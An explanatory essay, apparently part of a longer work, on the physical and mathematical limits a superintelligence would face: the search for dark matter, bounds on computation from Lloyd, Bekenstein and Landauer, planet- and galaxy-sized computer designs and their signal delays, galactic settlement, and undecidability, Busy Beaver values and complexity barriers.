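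There may be no dark matter, if the accepted law of gravity is wrong. Astronomers have faced a similar choice twice before. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they looked for an unseen planet and found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, but explaining that took a new law of gravity. Most physicists now favour dark matter, because it explains galaxy clusters and the afterglow of the Big Bang better than any rival law of gravity does.

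Physicists have tried to detect the particles directly. LUX-ZEPLIN, a detector about a mile underground in South Dakota, holds ten tonnes of liquid xenon and looks for the tiny flashes a particle would cause by striking a xenon atom. In December 2025 its team reported finding no dark matter in 417 days of data, though they did see signs of neutrinos from the Sun. Results like this rule out some candidates without identifying the right one.

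NASA's Fermi telescope may also have recorded evidence of dark matter. It has detected more gamma rays from the centre of our galaxy than astronomers expected. Dark matter particles could produce the excess by destroying one another, but so could thousands of faint pulsars, the spinning remains of dead stars. In 2025 the astronomer Tomonori Totani found a different excess in 15 years of Fermi data and argued that it fitted dark matter. But the particles he proposed should also make small nearby galaxies glow more brightly in gamma rays than they seem to.

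A superintelligence could examine all these records together and calculate what traces each candidate would have left in them. It might find that the answer has been there for years, as it was with Mercury. More probably, several candidates would fit everything recorded so far, and the system would have to choose the measurement most likely to distinguish them. For example, a sensitive enough radio telescope could look for the faint pulsars one by one. If dark matter affects ordinary matter only through gravity, detectors like LUX-ZEPLIN will never find it. The system would then have to look for small differences in how dark matter clumps, which might not be enough to identify it.

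## Extending the system from a planet to a galaxy

A system that couldn't identify dark matter from existing records would need better instruments, and perhaps more computers to analyse the data. People who forecast an ever-growing superintelligence assume that it could keep adding both, first across a planet, then around a star and finally across a galaxy. There is plenty of energy for this. The world's data centres drew about 55 gigawatts on average in 2025, and the Sun gives off about 7 million billion times as much (Gurses, 2026, *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*). But physics limits what a computer can do with a given amount of energy and matter, and distance slows communication between its parts.

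### Limits on speed, memory and erasure

To compute anything, a machine has to change from one state to another that can be told apart from it, for example by flipping a bit from 0 to 1. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, which gets shorter as the energy goes up. If E is the average energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π (about 10^−34 joule-seconds), one change takes at least πħ/2E seconds. That gives a speed limit:

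operations per second ≤ 2E/πħ

Sharing the energy among more parts doesn't increase the system's total speed. If a thousand parts each get a thousandth of the energy, each runs a thousandth as fast.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (2000) applied this limit to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre computer. By E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, so the computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer on the standard list through 2025, performs about 1.8 × 10^18 calculations a second, though each calculation takes many elementary operations.

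An object's memory capacity depends on how many distinguishable states it can be in, and each additional bit requires twice as many. Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter confined to a litre could store about 2 × 10^31 bits if all its mass were converted to radiation.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein had found a more general ceiling, which applies to anything with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R:

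bits ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

Here c is the speed of light and ln 2 is about 0.69. For a kilogram in a litre, the Bekenstein bound allows about 10^42 bits, far more than Lloyd's radiation could hold. Black holes reach the bound exactly, but ordinary matter comes nowhere near it.

There is also a cost in heat, which Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. The laws of physics don't let the difference disappear, so it has to go somewhere else, usually into the random motion of nearby molecules. At an absolute temperature T, this releases a minimum amount of heat:

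energy per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. One switching event on a fast modern chip takes more than 200,000 times as much, according to the figures Gurses uses, even though the energy per operation has fallen about 500-billion-fold since 1950.

A computer can avoid the heat that Landauer's principle requires if it never erases anything. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run in reversible steps, which a machine could undo one by one. But correcting an error means erasing it. A system that observes the world also fills its memory with data it couldn't have predicted, and eventually it has to erase some of it to make room. A machine that only thought could therefore run very cool, but one that kept learning about its surroundings would have to give off heat.

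The speed limit is less certain than the other two. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) described theoretical quantum systems whose computing speed, relative to their energy, grows without limit as the computation gets longer. He argued that energy alone doesn't limit speed, and that establishing a limit also requires assumptions about how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel. For a computer the size of a galaxy, the speed of signals matters much more than the speed of each part.

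### Why nobody could build Lloyd's computer

To reach these limits, Lloyd's computer would have to convert its whole mass into radiation at about 600 million degrees. He compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Nobody knows how to contain that in a litre, let alone program it.

It would also make mistakes. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would release about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, through the surface of a box the size of a milk carton. Ordinary computers avoid these problems by leaving nearly all their energy locked up in their mass and using billions of electrons to store each bit, which is wasteful but makes them reliable.

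Lloyd thought one bit per atom was a more realistic goal. A kilogram of ordinary matter could then store about 10^25 bits and perform about 10^40 operations a second. But reading out even 10^23 bits one after another, at a trillion bits a second, would take more than 3,000 years.

### How delay grows with size

In 1999 the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg asked what these limits would mean for computers as large as planets. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measured the effect of delay with a ratio he called S:

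S = size / (signal speed × cycle time)

The cycle time is how long one part takes to complete a basic step. S is therefore roughly the number of steps a part can complete while a signal crosses the whole system. In a human brain, signals travel about 10 centimetres at about 100 metres a second, and a neuron's cycle takes about a millisecond, so S is about 1. Sandberg got about 3 for the Internet of 1999.

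S rises as the system gets larger or its parts get faster. A mind that worked at human speed and sent its signals at the speed of light could be about 30,000 kilometres across before delays began to slow it down. If it thought a thousand times faster, that limit would fall to about 30 kilometres. The high speeds that forecasters predict would therefore make it harder for a large system to work as a single mind.

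### A computer the size of a planet

Sandberg's design for a planet-sized computer, called Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It couldn't be much bigger, because a solid diamond ball with a radius over about 9,760 kilometres would collapse under its own weight. Sandberg estimates that Zeus could store up to 10^47 bits.

Almost the whole ball is wiring. The processors and memory form a layer about 1,350 metres thick at the surface, and the connections between them take up some 2,200 times as much space, even though only one in a hundred is long. The problem gets worse with size. If the radius doubles and the ball is filled in the same way, there are eight times as many processors to connect and the long connections are twice as long, so the long connections need sixteen times as much room.

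A signal takes about 0.04 seconds to travel between two typical points on the surface. The parts of Zeus switch once every picosecond (a trillionth of a second), so S is about 4 × 10^10. Each part could take about 40 billion steps before a signal it sent reached a distant part.

Sandberg keeps Zeus at 4 degrees above absolute zero, where erasing a bit takes very little energy. But at that temperature the whole planet radiates only about 10 billion watts of heat, which limits it to 2.6 × 10^32 erasures a second. At that rate Zeus would need about 12 million years to erase its memory once. It would therefore work best as an archive, or as a machine that computes almost entirely in reversible steps.

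In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg looked at hotter machines. A solid ball that produced as much heat throughout as a dense modern chip, and cooled only through its surface, would melt if its radius were more than about 29 centimetres. With a more efficient kind of circuit, the radius could reach 470 metres. Running those circuits at 3% of full speed would cut their heat a thousandfold and allow a radius of 470 kilometres. The larger ball would have a billion times the volume, so even at that speed it would do about 30 million times as much computing. A very large computer can therefore do more by running slowly. Pumped coolants and big radiators would help, but they take up space and lengthen signal delays. Sandberg concludes that a computer the size of Jupiter would be tough to build and that "Asteroid-sized ones are far easier."

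### A computer around a star

Uranos, another of Sandberg's designs, is a swarm of solar collectors and computers built from the planets of a solar system. The swarm orbits a Sun-like star at the same distance as the Earth orbits the Sun. Engineers call such a swarm a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. Uranos could store up to 10^52 bits, 100,000 times as many as Zeus. Powered by its star, it could erase about 10^46 bits a second, enough to clear its whole memory in about two weeks.

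The average delay between distant parts of Uranos is about 660 seconds, or 11 minutes. With picosecond switching, S is about 7 × 10^14. A user on one side of the swarm who needed an answer from the other side would wait about 22 minutes for the round trip, no matter how intelligent the swarm was.

Moving the swarm outwards would make it colder and so reduce the energy needed to erase each bit, but a colder swarm turns less of the starlight into useful work. Sandberg calculates that the best distance for erasing bits is about 4,500 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A signal from the star would take 26 days to get there. He considers a swarm of that size impractical because of the delay and because there isn't enough material to build it.

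### A computer the size of the Milky Way

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of a galaxy-sized computer, though Sandberg didn't design one. Suppose that 100 billion stars in the Milky Way each had a swarm like Uranos. Together, the swarms could store 10^11 × 10^52 = 10^63 bits. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a signal would take about 100,000 years, or 3 × 10^12 seconds, to cross it. Dividing that time by a picosecond gives an S of about 3 × 10^24.

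| System | Memory in bits | Typical delay | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | about 10^15 | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Zeus | up to 10^47 | 0.04 seconds | 4 × 10^10 |
| Uranos | up to 10^52 | 11 minutes | 7 × 10^14 |
| Milky Way | about 10^63 | 100,000 years | 3 × 10^24 |

If a galaxy-wide mind ran slowly enough to have an S of 1, like a brain, each cycle would take 100,000 years. If it had started at the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, it would have completed about 138,000 cycles by now. A neuron with a one-millisecond cycle completes that many in a little over two minutes.

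Moving everything closer together would shorten the delays, but only up to a point. The Milky Way has a mass of about 10^12 Suns, including its dark matter. Anything with that mass becomes a black hole if it fits within a radius of about 0.3 light-years, even if it is spread evenly through that space and is therefore about 60,000 times thinner than the air at sea level. A signal would still take more than seven months to cross a galaxy packed almost that tightly, and S would still be about 2 × 10^19. Long before the galaxy became that compact, the builders would have to stop the whole mass from falling inwards and get rid of its heat.

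### How long it would take to settle the galaxy

The computers would first have to reach other stars. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) cites earlier estimates that fairly slow ships could settle the disc of the galaxy in 50 million to a billion years. It proposes a much faster plan, in which machines dismantle the planet Mercury and build a swarm of solar collectors from it. This takes about 31 years, because each new collector powers the mining of more material. The swarm then launches small probes that can copy themselves on arrival.

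In most earlier plans, settlers hopped from one star to the next. Armstrong and Sandberg would instead send probes straight to almost every star, and could settle nearly all of them within two or three generations of probes. Travel would then take up nearly all the time. At half the speed of light, a probe could cross the galaxy in about 200,000 years.

Even very slow probes would eventually spread across the galaxy. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, point out that stars drift past one another and carry any settlements with them. In their model, this drift alone takes settlers across the galaxy in about 300 million years, which is short compared with the galaxy's age of more than 10 billion years. If the number of settled systems keeps doubling, it grows from one to 100 billion in about 36 doublings.

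None of this shows that anyone will settle the galaxy. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that self-copying probes would be so dangerous and hard to control that nobody would build them. Settlements can also fail, and when Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues gave them limited lifetimes in their model, the galaxy sometimes never filled up. Still, the journey times don't rule out a patient machine spreading its computers across the galaxy.

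The speed of light would slow the system's growth once it spread to other stars. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, report that the electricity AI uses has been growing by about 15% a year. On their figures, if the world's total energy use grew that fast, it would equal the Sun's output in about 200 years, and further growth would need other stars. The number of stars within reach depends on the volume of space the system has settled, which grows by 15% a year when the radius grows by about 5%. Once the radius is 20 light-years, 5% of it is one light-year, so the edge of the settled region has to move outwards at the speed of light, the fastest it can go. A sphere of that size contains only about a hundred of the galaxy's stars. From then on, the number of stars can grow at most in proportion to the cube of the time, which is far slower than exponential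 growth.

### Beyond the galaxy

The expansion of the universe permanently limits how far the system could spread beyond the Milky Way and its neighbours. Gravity holds our galaxy together, but distant galaxies are moving away from us, and the expansion is speeding up. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies, and probes launched at half the speed of light about 116 million. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes the expansion as a crucial drag on anything that spreads more slowly than light.

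A probe could reach some galaxies that are too far away for its messages to reach home. Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, assumed that the expansion of the universe is driven by a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never changes. If so, a signal sent now from more than about 14 billion light-years away will never reach us. If a probe leaves today at almost the speed of light, its messages will reach home only if it sends them before it is more than halfway to that distance.

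A probe that stops closer has a deadline for sending its results home. If it stops a quarter of the way to the horizon, its computers can work for about 15 billion years before that deadline. They can keep computing afterward, but any later results will never reach home.

Krauss and Starkman also asked how much computing one place could do if machines collected all the matter they could reach, turned it into energy and beamed it home. The expansion of the universe would weaken the beams. It also keeps space slightly above absolute zero, so erasing a bit would always take some energy. They calculated that the collected energy could process a finite total of about 1.35 × 10^120 bits over the universe's whole future. The total would be smaller if the expansion sped up more than a cosmological constant implies. Their calculation assumes that processing each bit uses the minimum energy Landauer's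 principle requires for erasing one, so reversible steps could make the energy last longer.

### What can be everywhere at once

A finished library is easy to spread over a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a diamond that stores 5 × 10^22 bits per gram, using two kinds of carbon atom for 0 and 1. All the text on the searchable web would fit in less than a millionth of a gram of it. Every probe could carry a copy of the library. Facts like a recorded birthday or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis don't go out of date on the way, so anyone at any star could look them up without waiting for a signal.

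News would take a long time to cross a galaxy. If the inhabitants of one star system discover what dark matter is, scientists on the far side of the galaxy may not hear of it for 100,000 years, and may spend much of that time looking for the same answer. The copies of the library will also come to differ. Two systems 50,000 light-years apart might revise the same entry in the same year, and neither could detect the conflict for 50,000 years.

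Distance hampers joint thought most, although this depends on the problem. Suppose a search would take one solar system a billion years but can be split into equal, independent parts. If 100 billion systems took one part each, the search itself would take about four days. Sending out the parts and collecting the results would take up to 200,000 years, but that is still 5,000 times faster than one system working alone. Bostrom's collective superintelligence does best at this kind of work.

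Suppose each step of a problem depends on the one before, and two systems on opposite sides of the galaxy have to exchange results a thousand times. The messages alone would take 100 million years. The systems would do better to each solve the problem alone, or to bring the relevant knowledge together in one place. A galaxy of computers can therefore do far more computation in total than one swarm, but it won't necessarily solve any particular problem sooner.

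### A record of every particle

The 10^63 bits in the table aren't nearly enough to record every atom in the galaxy. The Milky Way's stars contain about 10^68 atoms, so there would be one bit for every 100,000 of them, and describing a single atom's position and speed takes many bits.

Better memory would help, but no memory inside a galaxy could record the galaxy's complete state. Three light switches have eight possible settings, and one of those switches, which can only be on or off, can't record which of the eight is current. In the same way, a memory inside a galaxy has fewer possible states than the whole galaxy, because everything outside the memory can vary too. At least two different states of the galaxy must therefore produce the same record. This is true even if the memory is a black hole, which could in theory store far more than ordinary matter.

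In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd did a similar calculation for the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang. He found that its matter can register about 10^90 bits, but only if every particle is used. A computer that accurately simulated all of it would need at least as many bits, so nobody could build one from only part of that matter.

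Patterns make some records shorter. The atoms in a crystal sit in regular rows, so a brief description covers billions of them, but the atoms in a hot star move almost at random, so no brief description can cover them all. Few questions need this much detail. A thousand bits would be more than enough to record a star's position, mass, temperature and main ingredients. At that size, a catalogue of 100 billion stars would take up about 12 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive today.

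### One mind or many

Sandberg doesn't think long delays rule out a very large mind. He points out that the human brain works in layers. Fast, low-level parts handle most perception and movement, and slower parts made up of many of these step in when needed. People still feel like one mind, even though they often become aware of what the lower levels do several hundred milliseconds after it happens. He suggests that a bigger mind could have more layers, each slower than the one below. The universe would seem to move at a comfortable speed to its top layer, as it does to people.

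Nothing in physics seems to forbid a galaxy-sized mind built in layers that run at different speeds. A human brain's slowest activity takes perhaps a hundred times as long as its fastest. If each layer of a galactic mind were a hundred times slower than the one below, about twelve steps would lead from picoseconds to 100,000 years.

But the top layer of such a mind wouldn't know what its parts know. It could receive only summaries up to 100,000 years old. Hayek's central planners had a similar problem because they relied on totals, though their totals were more recent. The lower layers could send more detail, but the top layer would then have to work through it all, and it can take only one step every 100,000 years.

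The parts would also have a very long time to diverge. A neuron completes only a few cycles before signals from the rest of the brain reach it, so it can't diverge far. A solar system in a galactic mind might act alone for twenty times as long as all of recorded history. In that time it would make discoveries and might change its methods or even its goals. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand have argued that self-copying probes would mutate and evolve much as living things do. Good error correction might prevent that, but even perfect copies of one program will reach different conclusions if they receive different evidence.

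A galaxy of linked computers would therefore be more like a civilisation with a shared library than like a person. Whether to call it one mind is partly a choice of words. Either way, someone who asks it a question will get an answer from the nearest part, based on whatever information has reached that part so far.

### What is happening now across the galaxy

The fifth test question was what is happening now across the galaxy. No system can know this in full, however large or intelligent it is. News from the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four years old when it reaches us, and news from the far side of the galaxy is about 75,000 years old. Computers at every star could record events nearby, but the news would not travel any faster.

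The system could predict much of the galaxy's current state. Stars move so regularly that it could calculate where nearly all of them are now, and most change very little in 100,000 years. It would be worse at predicting sudden events. Betelgeuse, a swollen red star several hundred light-years away, will explode within roughly the next 100,000 years. It may already have done so, and nobody near the Sun could find out before the light arrived. The system would also struggle to predict what its own distant parts had discovered or decided since their last message.

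Defining "now" is also difficult. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, observers who move differently disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. At a distance of 75,000 light-years, the Earth's motion around the Sun can shift the date that counts as "now" by about seven years in one direction, and six months later by about seven years in the other. The system could avoid this by choosing a standard, such as clocks at rest relative to the centre of the galaxy.

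With that standard and a witness at every star, the system could put together an account of what was happening across the galaxy this year. The centre is the best place to collect the reports, because no star in the disc is much more than 50,000 light-years from it. The account would be ready there in about 50,000 years.

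## Questions that cannot be computed, or cost too much to compute

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computer, however large or fast, can work out for every program whether it will ever stop. Some other questions could be answered in principle, but only with more computation than a computer the size of a galaxy could carry out.

### Why no program can judge every program

A program that prints "hello" once will obviously stop, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number won't, but other cases are harder. In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception, so it will stop only if Goldbach was wrong. A reliable way to tell whether programs stop would settle his conjecture and every other conjecture that a single counterexample would refute.

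Suppose somebody has such a method, in the form of a program called H. Give H the text of any program and the input that program will receive, and H always answers correctly, either "stops" or "runs forever". Then a programmer could do the following:

1. Write a new program, D, that contains H and takes the text of any program as its input.
2. Have D use H to find out what that program would do if it received its own text as input.
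3. Make D do the opposite. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if H answers "runs forever", D stops.
4. Run D on its own text.

If H answers that D stops, D loops forever. If H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no program can always answer correctly. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it also rules out methods nobody has thought of yet.

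If a program stops, anyone can find this out by running it for long enough. Programs that never stop are the difficult case, because however long one has run, it might still stop later.

### Gödel's limit on proof

Five years before Turing's paper, the logician Kurt Gödel had found a related limit on what mathematicians can prove. His first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, applies to any set of axioms that meets three conditions:

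- The axioms are consistent, which means that nobody can derive a contradiction from them.
- A computer could list them.
- They are strong enough to derive the basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

For any such axioms, there is a statement about whole numbers that they neither prove nor refute.

The theorem fails if any one of these conditions is dropped. Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, including the false ones. If mathematicians took every truth about whole numbers as an axiom, every truth would be provable, but no computer could list the axioms. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that a suitable set of axioms for addition alone is enough to prove or disprove every statement about adding whole numbers.

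Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. This gives a short proof of Gödel's theorem for axioms that prove only true statements. A computer can list every possible proof, starting with the shortest. If the axioms settled whether each program stops, the computer would always find a proof that it does or that it doesn't, which would contradict Turing's result. So some program never stops, even though the axioms can't prove that it never stops.

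### What follows for a superintelligence

A superintelligence that runs on computers is a program, so it can't answer every question about whether programs stop. Rewriting its own code wouldn't help, because the original program and its rules for rewriting itself together make up one program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) considers whether unusual physics could get around this limit. According to the physical Church–Turing thesis, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could compute anything that a physical process can. Quantum computers do some calculations much faster, but they can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't. Nobody can prove the thesis, though physicists know of no process that violates it.

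The theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer in every case, but they don't rule out answering any particular question. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture either stops or doesn't, so a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" correctly answers whether it stops. A superintelligence could study programs one at a time and invent a new method whenever the old ones failed. It would never get through all of them, but it might settle most of those that people cared about.

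A superintelligence could also adopt new axioms. Gödel's second theorem shows that axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so a system that believed its axioms were consistent could add that belief as another axiom. It could then prove more, but the longer list would still meet Gödel's conditions, so there would still be statements it could neither prove nor disprove. The system would also need a reason other than a proof to accept the new axiom. Mathematicians in this position check whether the axiom's other consequences seem right.

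The theorems also don't explain why a particular problem is still open. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372. Most of the others are probably just difficult.

Turing's theorem is about judging every possible program. Engineers can still write a particular program so that they can prove what it will do, although the proof covers only what they thought to specify. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) therefore goes too far in concluding that limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. Fox similarly argues that Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to many other questions about programs, doesn't in general show that it is impossible to decide whether a machine is intelligent or moral.

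### Whether people escape the limit

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds aren't machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. For any machine that proves theorems from a consistent set of axioms, Gödel's method produces a statement that the machine can't prove. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true. Lucas and Penrose conclude that the person knows something that the machine can't.

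But the person can see that the statement is true only if they know that the machine's axioms are consistent, and they may be wrong about that. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it. Gödel's reasoning proves only that the statement is true if the axioms are consistent, and the machine can prove that too, from the same axioms.

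People also have blind spots. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with a sentence to the effect that Lucas can't consistently assert this sentence. Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by agreeing. Fox points out that people who calculate by following rules with pen and paper can compute only what a Turing machine can, even with unlimited time and help from very advanced machines.

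Penrose argues that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. Nobody has found such a process, and if somebody did, engineers could presumably build machines that used it. So the theorems give no good reason to think that people could know something that no possible machine could.

### The Busy Beaver

The limit applies even to tiny programs. Turing based his proof on very simple imaginary computers, now called Turing machines. Each one has an endless tape of 0s and a few states. Each state has one rule for reading a 0 and another for reading a 1. The rule makes the machine write a digit, move one place left or right, and then either enter a particular state or halt.

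In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how many steps a machine with n states can run before halting. The maximum is S(n), the Busy Beaver function, and its first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Anyone who knew S(n) could tell whether any n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never halt. No program can do this for every n, so none can compute S(n) for every n.

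In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this was the record required showing that each of the nearly 17 trillion other five-state machines either halts within that many steps or never halts. A group of volunteers, most of them working together online, finished the proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof leaves out machines that only duplicate others and settles the remaining 181,385,789 one by one. The proof checker Coq verified it, and in July 2026 volunteers translated it into Lean, mostly with Claude.

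The value for six states is far larger. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page kept by researchers in this field, a machine found in June 2025 halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), or 1 followed by ten billion zeros. In the record, the value of a tower of a little over eight tens sets the number of tens in a second tower, and the value of that tower sets the number of tens in a third.

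Not counting duplicates, 608 six-state machines were still undecided on 30 October 2026. One of the hardest, Antihydra, works through the sequence 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on, where each number is one and a half times the last, rounded down. In effect, it keeps a score, adding 2 for each even number and subtracting 1 for each odd one, and it halts if the score ever falls below zero. If odd and even numbers turn up as randomly as heads and tails, the score rises by an average of half a point per number. After a million numbers it would be around 500,000, and the chance of it later falling below zero would be less than one in 10^100,000. Antihydra therefore almost certainly runs forever, but nobody has proved it.

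Standard set theory can't prove whether some larger Turing machines ever halt. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described one with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records that others had found one with 432 states by August 2025. Between 11 and 21 October 2026, four new records brought this down to 215 states, with ChatGPT and Claude helping on most of them. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states or fewer would be enough.

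The 215-state machine works through every possible proof in set theory and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If set theory is consistent, the machine never halts, but set theory can't prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. It can't prove the value of S(215) either, because it could then prove that the machine was still running after S(215) steps and so would never halt. A superintelligence that accepted only the axioms of set theory could therefore never prove what S(215) is.

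### Problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

Brcic and Yampolskiy distinguish limits on deduction from intractability, in which memory or computing power runs out before the calculation ends. For example, you may need an enormous search to find out whether some numbers in a list of very long numbers add up to exactly a given total, but you can check a proposed selection with a few additions.

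Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a fast method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution with a fast method, and it includes the problem of the long numbers. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

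Whether P equals NP matters a great deal to a machine trying to learn everything, because finding a formal proof of limited length is an NP problem. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, which is usually far less work than finding one. If P equals NP, and the method for solving NP problems is fast in practice, a computer could quickly find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. Most computer scientists think P and NP are different.

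### A search that would use up the Sun

The simplest way to solve the problem of the long numbers is to try every selection. Each number is either in or out, so a list of n numbers has 2^n selections. If the supercomputer El Capitan could try 1.8 × 10^18 selections a second, it would take less than a second for a list of 60 numbers, about 22 years for 90 and about 23 billion years for 120.

A much bigger computer would help little. Converting the Sun's entire mass into energy would yield about 1.8 × 10^47 joules. Suppose a computer ran at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, and trying one selection took only the minimum energy for erasing one bit. It could then try about 7 × 10^69 selections, or 2^232, enough to try every selection from a list of 232 numbers. Converting 100 billion Suns would extend the list to only about 268 numbers.

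A computer that never erased anything could avoid using this energy, but each step would still take time. At Lloyd's theoretical speed limit, a computer with the mass of the Sun could go through every subset of a list of 327 numbers in ten billion years.

A better method helps much more than extra energy. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni suggested splitting the list into two halves, computing the total of every selection from each half, and then looking for one total from each half that together add up to the target. This takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, so the energy of one Sun would be enough for about 464 numbers. That is 232 more than before, compared with the 36 added by using 100 billion Suns. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of recent results from one of OpenAI's models, includes a method that takes about 2^(0.49n) steps, which would raise the figure to about 473.

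The energy of a star limits only a search that tries every possibility, and some long lists can be solved without one. If the numbers are small enough that no total exceeds a million, the computer can keep a record of which totals it can reach. Engineers also routinely solve some NP problems with a million unknowns, because the problems that come up in chip design have patterns that good software can use. A superintelligence would probably find many more such patterns.

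### Limits that somebody has proved

Nobody has proved that every method for solving the hardest NP problems is slow. A proof would have to rule out every fast method, including those nobody has thought of. Turing ruled out every method for predicting whether a program will halt by showing how to build, for any such method, a program that does the opposite of what the method predicts. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that this type of argument can't settle P versus NP on its own.

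Attempts to prove that a problem is hard to compute often fail because they assume too much about how a method must work. In 2025 a journal published a claimed proof that no method does much better than exhaustive search on one NP problem. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the argument "falls far short of a proof" because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible methods.

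One recent result shows how far away a proof that P and NP differ may be. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports a proof that the size of a circuit for checking whether all the items in a list are different must grow slightly faster than the length of the list. For problems of this sort, earlier proofs had shown only that circuits must grow in proportion to the length. To prove by this route that P and NP differ, somebody would have to find an NP problem whose circuits must grow faster than every fixed power of the length of the input.

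Some problems outside NP have been proved to need at least a certain amount of computation, and for a few of them that amount is enormous. In *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic* (2002), Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer studied a simple language for making statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them, such as "every finite set that isn't empty has a largest member". Unlike Turing's problem, this one has a procedure that solves it, by deciding whether each sentence in the language is true. But Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that a circuit that decides every sentence of up to about 600 symbols would need more than 10^120 gates, the parts that each combine two bits into one.

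Their proof starts from the fact that there are far more possible tables of answers than small circuits, so most tables need a huge circuit to produce them. The language can describe one such table in a few hundred symbols. A circuit that decided all the short sentences could therefore produce any entry in that table, so it must be huge too.

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could build this circuit. Reusing gates wouldn't help much, because each use counts as a separate gate in the proof. Lloyd estimated that the universe can have performed only about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang.

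A superintelligence could still decide many of these sentences, including the easy example above. But the theorem rules out a practical machine that decides all of them, and no future discovery can change that.

### Barriers that fell in 2026

Limits that have been conjectured but not proven are less secure, and AI disproved several of them in 2026. Multiplication is the most familiar example. The method taught in schools takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers, or a trillion steps for million-digit numbers. Mathematicians gradually reduced this to about n log n, or roughly 20 million steps for numbers of that length. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that no method could do better.

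On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a method for multiplying two n-digit numbers whose running time grows more slowly than n log n. It also beat n log n for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its separate frequencies. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new running time as n(log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". By that formula, multiplying two numbers with as many digits as there are atoms in the observable universe would take less than one step in 100 billion fewer than n log n.

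For the Fourier transform, the improvement grew within weeks. Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) that on 24 November OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough in the standard model of such calculations, and that no method in this model can use substantially fewer. This limit replaces a higher one that people had believed in but not proved. For a million measurements, the new formula gives about 4.5 million operations instead of 20 million, but it leaves out a constant factor that could cancel the gain in practice.

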